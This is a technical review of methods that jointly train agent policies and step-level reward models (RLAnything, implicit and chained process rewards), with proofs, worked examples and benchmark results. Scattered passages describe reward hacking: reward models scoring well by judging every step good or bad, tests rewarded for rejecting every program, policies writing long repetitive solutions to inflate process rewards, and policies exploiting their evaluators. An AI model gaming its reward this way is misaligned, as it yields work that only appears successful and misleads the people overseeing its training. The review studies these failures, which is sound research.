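The proof takes one verdict from each step and subtracts the failed episode's verdict from the successful one's. The expected difference is 2(p₊ + p₋ − 1), which is positive exactly when a "good" verdict is more likely on the successful episode's step than on the failed one's. In that case, by the law of large numbers, the average difference over many verdicts will almost certainly be positive too. A model that always answers "good" has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so the expected difference is 0 and its verdicts cannot separate the two episodes.

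For a finite number of verdicts, the theorem gives a lower bound:

precision ≥ 1 − e^(−m(p₊ + p₋ − 1)²/4).

With m = 3 the bound is very loose. If p₊ and p₋ are both 0.6, it guarantees a precision of only 3%. If both are 0.75, it guarantees 17%, while a direct calculation gives 83%. Even for a perfect model, with both equal to 1, it guarantees only 53%, although the actual precision is 100%. Guaranteeing 90% takes 37 verdicts per step when both are 0.75 and 231 when both are 0.6. The bound is looser than it has to be, because the proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, whose usual form gives an exponent twice as large. But at 0.75 and three verdicts, the larger exponent raises the guarantee only to 31%.

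The theorem also treats p₊ and p₋ as fixed, which is correct for one pair of steps but not for an average over many. An average sum above 1 therefore does not guarantee good separation. Suppose the model calls half of the steps in successful episodes good every time, the other half good 40% of the time, and each step in failed episodes good 50% of the time. On average p₊ is 0.7 and p₋ is 0.5, so the sum is 1.2. With unlimited verdicts, however, steps of the second kind always rank below those from failed episodes, and precision settles at 50%.

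For some pairs of steps, no reward model can meet the condition. Suppose a successful episode and the fridge episode are identical up to and including "clean the cup". The reward model gets the same text in both cases, so if it answers "good" with probability 0.8, then p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.2. p₊ and p₋ sum to 1 whatever that probability is. The reward model can raise the sum above 1 only by distinguishing steps that visibly differ, such as putting the cup in the microwave and putting it in the fridge.

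The theorem does not include step validity, so a model can have high precision without being able to judge validity. As an extreme example, suppose every successful attempt at the cup task included the bowl mistake and every failed attempt began correctly. A model that called the bowl step good and the correct step bad would have p₊ = p₋ = 1, the best possible score, even though all of those verdicts would be wrong.

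### The same idea for unit tests

A theorem about outcomes made more sense in its original setting, unit testing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write both programs and unit tests, which are short checks that run a program on an input and compare its output with the expected one. They defined reward precision as the probability that a correct program passes more of the generated tests than an incorrect one, and proved that it approaches 1 as the number of tests grows if and only if a combined measure of the tests' accuracy and strictness is positive. A unit test only has to predict the outcome, because its purpose is to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

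*RLAnything* applies this design to its coding experiments, where the reward model writes unit tests instead of judging steps. The checker is a set of trusted tests supplied with each problem. A generated test counts as correct if every program that passes the trusted tests also passes it. A correct test earns one point for each incorrect program it rejects. Any other test loses one point for each incorrect program it lets through.

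Suppose the policy writes 32 programs, of which 12 are correct. A generated test that accepts all 12 and rejects 15 of the 20 incorrect ones gets a reward of 15. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts five incorrect ones gets −5, and a trivial test that accepts every program gets 0. Because these rewards can take many values, standardising them across the tests for a problem preserves the difference between a strict test and a lenient one, but step verdicts lack this range of values.

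### Very easy and very hard tasks

Theorem 2 connects the reward to p₊ and p₋. Let c be the probability, before an update, that the reward model calls a given step good. With many verdicts, M is close to 2c − 1. At λ = 1, R is then 2c after a success and −2(1 − c) after a failure. When Wang and colleagues average the reward R × S over a task's episodes, they obtain a constant plus four times the sum of two terms:

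- p₊ × c, counted only in successful episodes;
- p₋ × (1 − c), counted only in failed episodes.

Maximising the reward therefore raises both quantities in Theorem 1, but with different weights. If the policy solves a task 90% of the time and 70% of the verdicts already match the outcome in both kinds of episode, the weight on p₊ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the weight on p₋ is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, a ratio of nine to one. On such a task the reward model can earn a high reward by judging every step good, which matches the outcome in nine episodes out of ten but leaves p₊ + p₋ at 1. On a task that the policy almost always fails, judging every step bad works equally well.

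By the theorem, the ratio of the weights goes to zero as failure becomes certain and to infinity as success becomes certain. The last line of the published proof reverses the failure case, but the version in the theorem is correct because the weight on p₊ is zero in every failed episode.

Theorem 2 concerns the reward before standardisation, whereas Algorithm 1 trains on the standardised version, so the theorem does not describe the actual update. Standardising removes the factors c and 1 − c, because they come from the size of R, but it doesn't change the number of successful and failed episodes. On the task with 90% success, nine times as many episodes still push towards "good" as towards "bad", provided that split votes are about equally common in successful and failed episodes. The argument for tasks of moderate difficulty therefore still holds.

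Wang and colleagues respond by rewriting tasks during training. A language model proposes an easier version of a task when the policy's success rate falls below 20% (at most one success in eight episodes) and a harder version when it rises above 80% (at least seven). The language model also receives a summary of the policy's likely errors, drawn from the steps that the reward model labeled bad.

In one of Wang and colleagues' AlfWorld examples, the policy had to clean a potato and put it in the microwave, and it succeeded once in eight attempts. The house had three cups but only two potatoes, so the rewriting model made the task easier by substituting a cup, and the success rate rose to 50%. It made another task harder by replacing a remote control with a credit card, the only one in the house, and the success rate dropped from 100% to 25%. For computer tasks, the rewriting model can add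 or remove hints. Changing the goal of a computer task requires a new checker script, so the researchers prepared alternative versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance.

A rewritten task replaces the original only if the policy's results show the intended change in difficulty. A harder version must have a lower success rate than the original but stay above 20%, and an easier one must have a higher rate but stay below 80%. Either way, the policy has solved the new task at least once, which rules out impossible rewrites. A task can satisfy this rule and still fall outside the intended range. For example, adding hints to a spreadsheet task raised its success rate from 0 to 12.5%, which is an improvement but still below 20%. In the detailed version of the algorithm, the policy trains on such tasks, but the reward model trains only on tasks within the range.

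At the edges of that range, the ratio of successes to failures is four to one or one to four, which is much more balanced than nine to one. The restriction is also necessary in coding. If none of the 32 programs is correct, a generated test cannot reject a correct program, so every test counts as correct. The highest reward then goes to a test that rejects every program, even if its expected output is wrong.

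Training on tasks with balanced success rates can still make the verdicts on individual steps wrong. A task with a 50% success rate may contain a recoverable mistake with a promise of 0.6, and training will push the verdict on that mistake towards "good". In the countertop example, the success rate was 25%, which is within the permitted range, but most updates pushed the verdict on a correct first step towards "bad".

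### Whether self-consistency protects step quality

Wang and colleagues want the reward model to judge a step's effect on the rest of the episode as well as its logical correctness, and they instruct it to do so. By that standard, some of the errors above don't count as errors. A mistake that the policy can easily undo does little harm, and a policy trained to succeed has no strong reason to avoid it. The argument is reasonable for agents, where validity is often hard to define. It fits the bowl step better than the countertop step, whose low promise reflects the policy's weakness at later steps, so a verdict of "bad" there gives no information about what the policy should change at that step.

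Wang and colleagues' other defence is the self-consistency term. On the project page, they describe the supervision as a combination of outcome and self-consistency signals, and they explain in the paper that a larger λ puts more emphasis on the quality of the step and less on predicting the outcome. Algorithm 1 does not support this for the reward model at the default settings. With three verdicts, λ has no effect below 3, and above 3 the emphasis shifts all at once, leaving no outcome information.

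If the code subtracts the mean without dividing, the term does offer some protection, and its extent can be calculated. With three verdicts, the net push towards "good" over many episodes is positive when

(2 × promise − 1) + (λ/3)(2c − 1) > 0,

where c is again the probability that the model calls the step good. The factor of one third arises because only split votes contribute, and their mean is 1/3 or −1/3. At λ = 1, a model that calls a step good 80% of the time will keep that opinion as long as the promise is above 0.4, whereas with the division it would need 0.5. The effect is limited even for a very confident model. Steps with a promise above 2/3 always move towards "good" and those below 1/3 always move towards "bad", whatever the model thinks of them. The bowl step, at 7/8, is well beyond the reach of the protection.

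Between those limits, training pushes the model towards whichever verdict it already gives more often, even if that verdict is wrong. Suppose the model labels a sound step "good" only 40% of the time. Training that follows the majority makes "bad" more common, which enlarges the majority for "bad" and lowers the 40% further. If the model starts at 60%, the same process pushes it towards the right verdict. Emphasising self-consistency therefore improves verdicts on steps that the untrained model already judges correctly more often than not, and worsens them on the rest.

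## What happened when reward models were trained this way

Wang and colleagues tested consistency feedback on computer use, a text game and programming. For each, they trained three versions of the system. The first trains the policy and keeps the reward model fixed. The second also trains the reward model with consistency feedback. The third does all of this and also rewrites tasks that are too easy or too hard.

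### The two agent experiments

The computer tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates desktop software from screenshots and a script checks the final state of the machine. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reads both images and text, served as both the policy and the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained on 230 tasks for 240 steps and held back 139 others, which involve the Chrome browser or several applications, to test the agent on new tasks. Their "in-domain" score also covers 230 tasks, so it apparently measures performance on the training tasks.

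In AlfWorld, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the reward model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training ran for 200 steps on about 3,500 tasks. The tests used 140 other in-domain tasks and 134 out-of-distribution ones.

To test the reward models, Wang and colleagues had a policy attempt each of OSWorld's multiple-application tasks and each out-of-distribution AlfWorld task 16 times. For process accuracy, the step labels were a stronger model's majority verdicts. The results, in percent, were:

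| Version | OSWorld process accuracy | OSWorld outcome accuracy | AlfWorld process accuracy | AlfWorld outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 86.0 | 55.2 | 47.0 | 59.6 |
| Trained reward model | 88.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 61.1 |
| Trained, with rewritten tasks | 91.3 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 62.5 |

Consistency feedback alone raised process accuracy by 2.7 points on OSWorld and 5.4 on AlfWorld. Rewritten tasks added another 2.6 and 4.0 points, so consistency feedback accounts for slightly more than half of the total gain on both benchmarks.

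That split is approximate because rewriting tasks also changes what the policy learns, and therefore which episodes the reward model receives. The detailed algorithm also trains the reward model only on tasks that the policy solves 20–80% of the time, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the second version had the same restriction. If it did not, some of the gain credited to rewriting may come from leaving out very easy and very hard tasks.

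The rewritten tasks seem sound, since stronger models solved 96.0% of the rewritten OSWorld tasks and 96.7% of the rewritten AlfWorld tasks at least once in 16 attempts.

### How good the verdicts were

On AlfWorld, the untrained reward model scored 47.0% and the best trained one scored 56.4%. Each label is either good or bad, so a model that gave every step the more common label would score at least 50%, and might do at least as well as the best trained model. Wang and colleagues do not report what share of steps the stronger model labelled good, so the 86.0% on OSWorld is also hard to interpret. Without separate accuracies for good and bad steps, it is unclear whether training taught the reward models to tell the two apart or only changed how often they label a step good.

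Outcome accuracy has a similar problem. The untrained policy solved only 16.1% of the held-back OSWorld tasks, and it may have done about as badly on the multiple-application tasks alone. If so, and if outcome accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the outcome, a model that always answered "bad" would score about 84%, far above the best trained model's 60.4%. If outcome accuracy is instead the share of successful episodes that score higher than a failed one, guessing would give 50%. The description fits both definitions, and under either one the verdicts predict success only weakly.

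The labels came from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Qwen3-32B, which are larger relatives of the reward models and may make some of the same mistakes. The labelling prompts were also nearly the same as the reward models' prompts, with two differences. In AlfWorld, the labelling model judged whether the action suited the current observation, without the reward model's instruction to consider the goal. In OSWorld, the labelling prompt added an instruction to focus on the quality of the step. Both changes make the labels depend more on whether the step is valid, so a reward model could not raise its process accuracy merely by learning to predict outcomes, except where step validity and outcome coincide.

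Wang and colleagues repeated the test with other labelling models and with episodes from other policies:

| Change to the test | Fixed | Trained | Trained, with rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, labels from OpenCUA-72B | 83.4 | 86.2 | 89.9 |
| AlfWorld, labels from gpt-oss-20b | 40.5 | 49.8 | 52.2 |
| OSWorld, episodes by OpenCUA-7B | 84.7 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| AlfWorld, episodes by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 |

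The three versions always ranked in the same order. The last row is the most encouraging because the reward model was trained on attempts by a Qwen policy, yet it improved by 16.2 points on attempts by a Llama policy. It had evidently learned something that wasn't specific to the Qwen policy.

None of these labels came from people. Wang and colleagues report no score on CUARewardBench, an outside test for computer use that marks key good and bad actions in OSWorld episodes by seven agents. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) evaluates its step rewards on that benchmark.

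### What the policy gained

A more accurate reward model is useful for training only if the policy learns more from it. The policies' success rates, in percent, were:

| Version | OSWorld, training tasks | OSWorld, held-back tasks | AlfWorld, in-domain | AlfWorld, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Fixed reward model | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
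| Trained reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Trained, with rewritten tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. Training the reward model as well added 1.3 and 0.2 points on OSWorld and 4.5 and 2.5 points on AlfWorld.

These additions are small relative to the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues average three runs, so the 139 held-back OSWorld tasks make 417 attempts, and 0.2 points amounts to about one extra success. On the out-of-distribution AlfWorld tasks, 2.5 points is about ten extra successes in 402 attempts, which could easily be chance. Even the largest addition, 4.5 points, is only 19 extra successes in 420 attempts. The three runs appear to be repeated evaluations of a single trained policy, in which case they do not measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

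The paper's preprint gives an overall OSWorld gain of 9.1 points for the full system, while the conference abstract gives 8.5. That 0.6-point difference is larger than the 0.2 points that the trained reward model added on held-back tasks.

In AlfWorld, some of the policy's improvement may come from learning to write out its reasoning. The untrained policy often chose a command with little or no reasoning, and the reward model is instructed to give a verdict of −1 when reasoning is missing. The policy's responses lengthened rapidly early in training. Training with a fixed reward model can also produce this change, so it may explain part of the large first gain.

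Other work has reached much higher AlfWorld scores without a reward model. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained using ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards. Wang and colleagues' full system scored 60.2% with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The set-ups differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the gap raises the possibility that Wang and colleagues' policies were far from fully trained, and that a reward model would improve a better-tuned baseline by less.

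### Training on verdicts without outcomes

Wang and colleagues also used the trained reward model's step verdicts as the policy's only reward. On computer tasks, the policy learned more from these verdicts than from outcomes alone, although combining the two worked best. They describe the verdicts as outperforming human-labelled outcomes, meaning outcomes determined by human-written evaluation scripts.

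One plausible explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from outcomes when all eight attempts at a task fail. Step verdicts can still differ between those attempts, so the policy can learn which ones contained better steps. This matters most on hard tasks, where all eight attempts often fail.

The result does not show that outcomes are unnecessary, since the reward model had been trained on them. Wang and colleagues do not describe a run in which the untrained reward model was the only source of reward. On OSWorld, that model's verdicts already matched the stronger model's on 86.0% of steps, so training the policy on its rewards alone might have worked nearly as well.

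Step rewards alone can also fail badly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a small mathematics policy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with three existing process reward models and no answer labels. All three runs collapsed within 30–40 training steps. With one of the reward models, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20 and then fell to zero. Wang and colleagues' reward model had two possible advantages. It had been trained on similar tasks, and its input showed how the computer's screen changed after each action, which is harder for a policy to fake than a written argument.

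### Changing the weight of self-consistency

Wang and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the reward model's own verdicts, in AlfWorld over 100 training steps, keeping the λ in the policy's reward at 1:

| λ for the reward model | Process accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 51.8 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 62.4 |
| 4 | 57.4 | 60.2 |

Under the published algorithm, the first two settings should train the reward model identically. The outcome accuracies fit that prediction, but the process accuracies are 3.7 points apart. The test set has 2,144 episodes (134 tasks with 16 attempts each), which is too many for sampling error to explain the gap. Either the training runs varied or the code differs from the algorithm.

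At λ = 4, the algorithm follows the majority in every split vote, and the outcome has no influence on the reward model. Outcome accuracy fell to 60.2%, which fits this, since the untrained model scored 59.6%. The high process accuracy is more surprising, because training towards the majority helps only on steps where the majority is already right, and the untrained model's verdicts matched the labels only 47.0% of the time. The two results are compatible if the model's accuracy varies across steps. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on three-fifths of the steps and 27.5% on the others. Its average accuracy is then 47%, but its majority verdict will usually be right on that three-fifths of the steps, so training towards the majority could bring its accuracy close to 60%.

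If this is what happened, the best step verdicts in the ablation came from a reward model that learned nothing from outcomes, which would undercut the main reason for using the objective. Alternatively, the code may subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In that case, λ has a gradual effect and the outcome still influences the updates at λ = 4, which better fits the steady rise in process accuracy.

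The other runs don't settle the question. Wang and colleagues did not try λ = 0, which would remove the self-consistency term, or a version without the outcome term. They also did not assign outcomes to episodes at random, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning itself.

The results of varying the policy's λ are easier to interpret. With the reward model's λ fixed at 1, the policy's success rate was 48.0% at λ = 1/4, 54.1% at 1 and 53.3% at 4. Giving the step verdicts a weight above 1/4 therefore helped the policy, even though many of them disagreed with the stronger model's labels.

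### Unit tests as the reward model

The gains were much larger in programming, where the reward model writes unit tests. Wang and colleagues trained the same two Qwen2.5 models as in AlfWorld for 300 steps on about 4,500 competition problems from CodeContests.

The scoring rule can be written as a sum. Let c be 1 if a test accepts every program that passes the trusted tests, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of incorrect programs that it rejects. Up to a constant factor, the test's reward is

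c + d − 1.

A correct test that rejects 15 of 20 incorrect programs earns 0.75, while an incorrect test that rejects the same number earns −0.25. Wang and colleagues note that c and d correspond to p₊ and p₋ in Theorem 1, so the rule directly rewards the quantity in the theorem.

To evaluate the test writer, they generated 32 tests per problem and ran them on 16 programs by the untrained policy. The percentages below are for the fixed reward model, the trained one and the trained one with rewritten tasks:

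| Benchmark | Correct tests | Correct tests that also reject every incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 → 78.9 | 19.6 → 37.9 → 48.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 → 81.6 | 28.1 → 49.0 → 55.2 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 → 87.1 | 35.7 → 47.2 → 55.5 |

Almost all the improvement in correctness came from the objective rather than the rewritten tasks. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for step verdicts, because running a test on known programs shows whether the test is correct, with no need for another model.

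However, the correct tests became less strict after training. On CodeContests, the share that rejected every incorrect program fell from 82% to 55%, though rewritten tasks brought it back up to 64%. The scoring rule helps explain the drop. A correct test can't score below 0 and an incorrect test can't score above 0, so a model that often miscalculates the expected output gains most by choosing inputs it can handle reliably. Those inputs are probably less likely to expose an unusual bug.

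Better tests had little visible effect on the policy's programs. Training the test writer raised the share of correct programs by 1.2 points on LiveBench, 0.3 on LiveCodeBench and 0.7 on CodeContests. These gains may not be due to the tests, because in the detailed algorithm the policy's reward comes only from the trusted tests. A better test writer could therefore influence the policy only through rewritten tasks, which this version did not use.

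The tests are more clearly useful after training, when they are used to choose among finished programs. Wang and colleagues generated eight programs and eight tests per problem and kept the program that passed the most tests. The trained pair of models did better than the untrained pair with this method and with three more elaborate ones, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better tests and how much from better programs.

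### Other work that trains the policy and reward model together

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, *OpenClaw-RL*, comes from some of the same researchers. Wang, Chen and colleagues added step verdicts to the outcome in the same way. Compared with using outcomes alone, this raised the success rate from 0.31 to 0.33 on computer tasks and from 0.19 to 0.25 for a policy that solves mathematics problems with tools. The computer tasks were again the training tasks, and the mathematics test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. The reward models also seem to have stayed fixed, so these results support using step verdicts but do not show whether training reward models with consistency feedback helps.

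Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of joint training in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. They trained a reward model that scores whole responses, using fresh responses from a policy that was learning at the same time. The reward model received no outcomes or new human labels. It learned to score some responses above, and others below, its own estimate of the average score for that prompt. Its average accuracy on six established benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. When they froze the policy, accuracy reached only 76.5%, so more than half of the small gain depended on the policy's continued learning. With a weaker policy, accuracy reached 76.7% when the policy kept learning and 76.4% when it was frozen.

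The same experiments show that training a reward model on its own scores can easily make it worse. When Wang, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned estimate with the actual average score of the sampled responses, benchmark accuracy fell to 68.6%. Their objective differs from self-consistency among step verdicts, but both train a model on its own judgments, and small design changes can evidently reverse the effect.

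The improved reward model also helped train a policy that had played no part in the reward model's own training. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended responses, a new policy trained with the finished reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.24%, compared with 53.28% for the policy that had learned alongside the reward model and 51.68% for one trained with the original reward model. A developer may therefore do better to train a policy and reward model together, then discard that policy and train a new one with the finished reward model.

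*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a step scorer and a policy together on questions that require several searches. The training objective makes an episode's step scores add up to its outcome. The paper compared this scorer with AgentPRM, a step scorer that stayed frozen while the policy trained. Qwen3-4B answered 42.8% of HotpotQA questions exactly when trained with the joint scorer and 38.6% when trained with the frozen one. The joint scorer also did better on the other five combinations of dataset and policy, by 1.6 to 10.0 points.

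The comparison overstates the benefit of joint training because the frozen scorer also had a different objective and, unlike ARCO, did not write out criteria for each step. It does show that a frozen step scorer can be worse than none. In all six combinations, the policy trained with AgentPRM gave fewer exact answers than the better of two policies trained on outcomes alone. ARCO beat that better policy by 1.4 to 2.8 points. These results are for policies and do not show whether the step scores became more accurate.

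*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) provides some evidence that a model trained on outcomes can learn about the quality of reasoning. Han, Shan and colleagues train a small reward model on the policy's internal activations to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, and periodically update it with new solutions as the policy changes. Among correct solutions, its scores still correlated with another model's ratings of the reasoning, at 0.399 for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 0.355 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Differences in outcome cannot explain that correlation, because these solutions all had the same outcome. The reward model scores whole solutions, though, so the result does not show that it could locate a bad step.

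Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, combined results from several jointly trained systems and found that performance improved in most settings, but by less and less as training approached a plateau. They warn that a policy may have learned to exploit its evaluator even when its success rate is rising, and they recommend testing each component separately. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models separately from the policy, but their test of step quality relied on labels from another language model.

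## Training step scores through a combined prediction of the outcome

Consistency feedback compares each verdict with the outcome separately. If an episode fails, it pushes a split vote on a sound step towards "bad", even when a later step fully explains the failure. Another family of objectives uses all the steps together to predict the outcome. The reward model scores each step, a formula combines the scores into a prediction, and training corrects only that prediction. No step has its own label, so a step's score changes only through its effect on the prediction, and the formula determines which steps get credit or blame.

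Suppose a shop receives 12 boxes of 15 pencils and sends back 30 pencils, and a policy has to work out how many remain. Its solution has three steps: it writes the total as 12 × 15, calculates this as 180, then subtracts 30 and gets 140. The right answer is 150, so the outcome is a failure and the error is in step three. A reward model gives the steps error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Three simple formulas use these numbers very differently:

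| Formula | Predicted chance of failure | Blame on step 1 | Blame on step 2 | Blame on step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chained probabilities | 0.93 | 9% | 10% | 81% |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each step's share of the blame is proportional to how much the prediction changes when that step's error probability changes slightly. Training raises the error probabilities in these proportions after a failure and lowers them in the same proportions after a success.

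### Adding up the scores

When the prediction is an average or a sum of the step scores, training adjusts every step's score equally. The failed solution raises the error probability for the correct calculation of 180 as much as it does for the wrong subtraction. That calculation's error probability comes back down only if the same calculation also appears in successful solutions. A step's score therefore depends on how often similar steps appear in successes and failures, much as it does when a developer copies the outcome onto every step.

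The best-known method of this kind comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They start with two copies of a language model, train one and freeze the other as a reference. The score of a step is

r = β × log(probability of the step's text under the trained copy / probability under the reference),

where β is a constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and the score of the whole solution is the sum of its step scores. In one version, a logistic function turns the sum into a predicted chance of success, and training minimises the cross-entropy between that prediction and the outcome.

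If the pencil steps score 0.3, 0.2 and −0.9, the sum is −0.4 and the predicted chance of success is 40%. Because the episode failed, training then pushes all three scores down equally hard. At β = 0.05, a score of −0.9 means the trained copy gives the step a probability about 65 million times lower than the reference does. Spread evenly over 30 tokens, that makes each token about 0.55 times as likely.

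Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the scores up to any step has a meaning of its own. Let R be the final score of a completed solution. Then

partial sum = β × log(average of e^(R/β) over all continuations written by the reference model).

They conclude that the model learns the expected outcome at each step without step labels. The equation is exact, but it holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, because a model's probabilities over all possible continuations add up to 1. It shows that the partial sum forecasts the model's own final score. The partial sum forecasts the real outcome only to the extent that the final score predicts that outcome, and even then it measures how likely success is after a step rather than whether the step is valid.

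The average in the equation also weights the best continuations heavily. Suppose one continuation in eight has a final score of 1 and the others have −1. Their ordinary average is −0.75, but at β = 0.05 the partial sum is 0.90. As with a hard Monte Carlo label, one good continuation is enough to produce a high value. Yuan and colleagues prove that the partial sum always lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, approaching the average for large β and the maximum for small β. They argue that it could therefore be more accurate than either, since the average tends to be too low and the maximum too high. But lying between them does not guarantee this, particularly when the partial sum nearly equals one of them, as it does in this example.

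To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used the trained model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three policies. It chose a correct answer 48.4% of the time when trained with the cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with a loss that compares correct and incorrect solutions in pairs. Their reimplementation of Monte Carlo labelling reached 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version.

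With one attempt per problem, the three policies averaged 39.1%. Choosing solutions by the probabilities of the original Llama model, without any reward training, raised this to 45.8%, more than half of the gain to 50.4%. Adding Monte Carlo step labels in a further round of training did not help, as the average went from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues caution that these labels were noisy and that a better algorithm might still make use of step labels.

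Scoring by probability ratios has a weakness separate from the use of a sum. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared reward models that score this way with ones that compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text. Both kinds used the same six language models, data and loss. The ratio models did worse on responses that had been paraphrased or translated, because they depended more on the exact words. Raising the score of one response could lower the score of another with the same meaning. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds, the ratio models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues scored whole responses, but a model that scores steps also needs to recognise the same error in different words.

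*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* tests its models only by best-of-N selection. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* later tested the same method on ProcessBench, where the ratio models reached an average F1 of 32.5 with 7 billion parameters and 30.9 with 3 billion, compared with 27.8 and 21.8 for models trained on Monte Carlo labels. In best-of-N selection, however, the 7-billion-parameter Monte Carlo model did better, scoring 53.8% to the ratio model's 49.6%.

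### Chaining the probabilities

An alternative is to multiply. Let h be the probability that a step contains the first error, given that everything before it is sound. The probability that the whole solution is free of errors is then

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T),

where T is the number of steps. For the pencil solution, S is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call this conditional reward modelling and treat S as the probability that the final answer is right.

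If an episode succeeds, the loss is −log S. Because S is the product of (1 − h) over the steps, this loss equals the sum of −log(1 − h), which is the cross-entropy loss for labelling every step as correct. On successful episodes, chaining is therefore the same as copying the outcome to every step, and a mistake the agent recovered from, such as taking the bowl in the cup task, gets full credit.

If an episode fails, the loss is −log(1 − S), which is low as long as at least one step has a low score. The model already gives step three of the pencil solution a low score, so the loss is just 0.07 and the scores of the two sound steps hardly change. Labeling all three steps wrong would give a loss of 4.02, nearly all of it from the sound steps. With the combined prediction, a failure constrains individual steps less than a success does, which suits tasks like those in AgentProcessBench, where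 failure is weaker evidence about the steps than success.

The outcome still does not identify which step was wrong. Error probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the same S as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and so the same loss. A model could even set h to zero at every step before the last and predict the outcome using only h at the last step, where its input includes the whole solution.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by adding a loss for failed episodes that uses the position z of the first error:

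−log [ h_z × (1 − h₁) … (1 − h_(z−1)) ].

The loss is 0.43 with the correct position, step three, and would be 2.30 if the label wrongly gave step one. The positions come from Math-Shepherd, a public collection of mathematical solutions with Monte Carlo step labels, so the full method needs step labels as well as outcomes.

An ablation shows how much it depends on those labels. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems for which the reward model, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, chose a right answer:

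| Reward model | 8 solutions | 32 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained, no first-error labels | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| Chained, 10% of the labels | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| Chained, all the labels | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary outcome reward model | 51.6 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary process reward model | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

Without first-error labels, the chained model did worse than an ordinary outcome reward model, and the gap widened as it chose from more solutions. A model that put its whole prediction on the last step should do about as well as an outcome reward model, so that would not explain the gap. With a tenth of the labels, the chained model roughly matched the outcome reward model. With all of them, it beat the ordinary process reward model by 2.0 points when choosing from 128 solutions but trailed it by 1.2 points when choosing from eight.

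The chained scores were more useful for guiding a search. In beam search, a policy writes several partial solutions, and the reward model's scores determine which ones it continues. With a sampling size of 100, a chained model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the policy to a correct answer on 64.1% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 61.1% for the best alternative. One likely reason is that S has the same meaning in every solution, so it can be compared across solutions, unlike some other step scores.

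Chaining also helped in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Shan and colleagues rewarded each step with log(1 − h), which gives −0.11, −0.22 and −2.30 for the pencil steps. These rewards add up to log S and are never positive, so a policy cannot raise its total by adding steps. Policies trained with two other process reward models learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored well while their accuracy fell. The policy trained with chained rewards reached 77.8% on MATH-500 without an answer checker, compared with 76.2% for one rewarded only for right answers. On AIME 2024, the policy trained with chained rewards solved 43.3% of the problems, compared with 33.3% when the researchers added a reward for right answers, a difference of three problems. None of these tests measures how often the reward model finds the right step.

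A chain of this kind treats every error as permanent. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, remove this restriction by predicting two probabilities for each step. The break probability b is the chance that the step spoils sound work, and the repair probability c is the chance that it fixes spoiled work. If g is the probability that the work is sound, each step updates it by

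new g = g(1 − b) + (1 − g)c.

Suppose "take the bowl" has a break probability of 0.9, and "put it back" has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of zero. If g starts at 1, it falls to 0.1 after the first step and rises to 0.91 after the second. The model can therefore give the bowl step a bad score and still predict success, whereas in the chained model g would stay at 0.1. If every repair probability is zero, the update reduces to the chained product.

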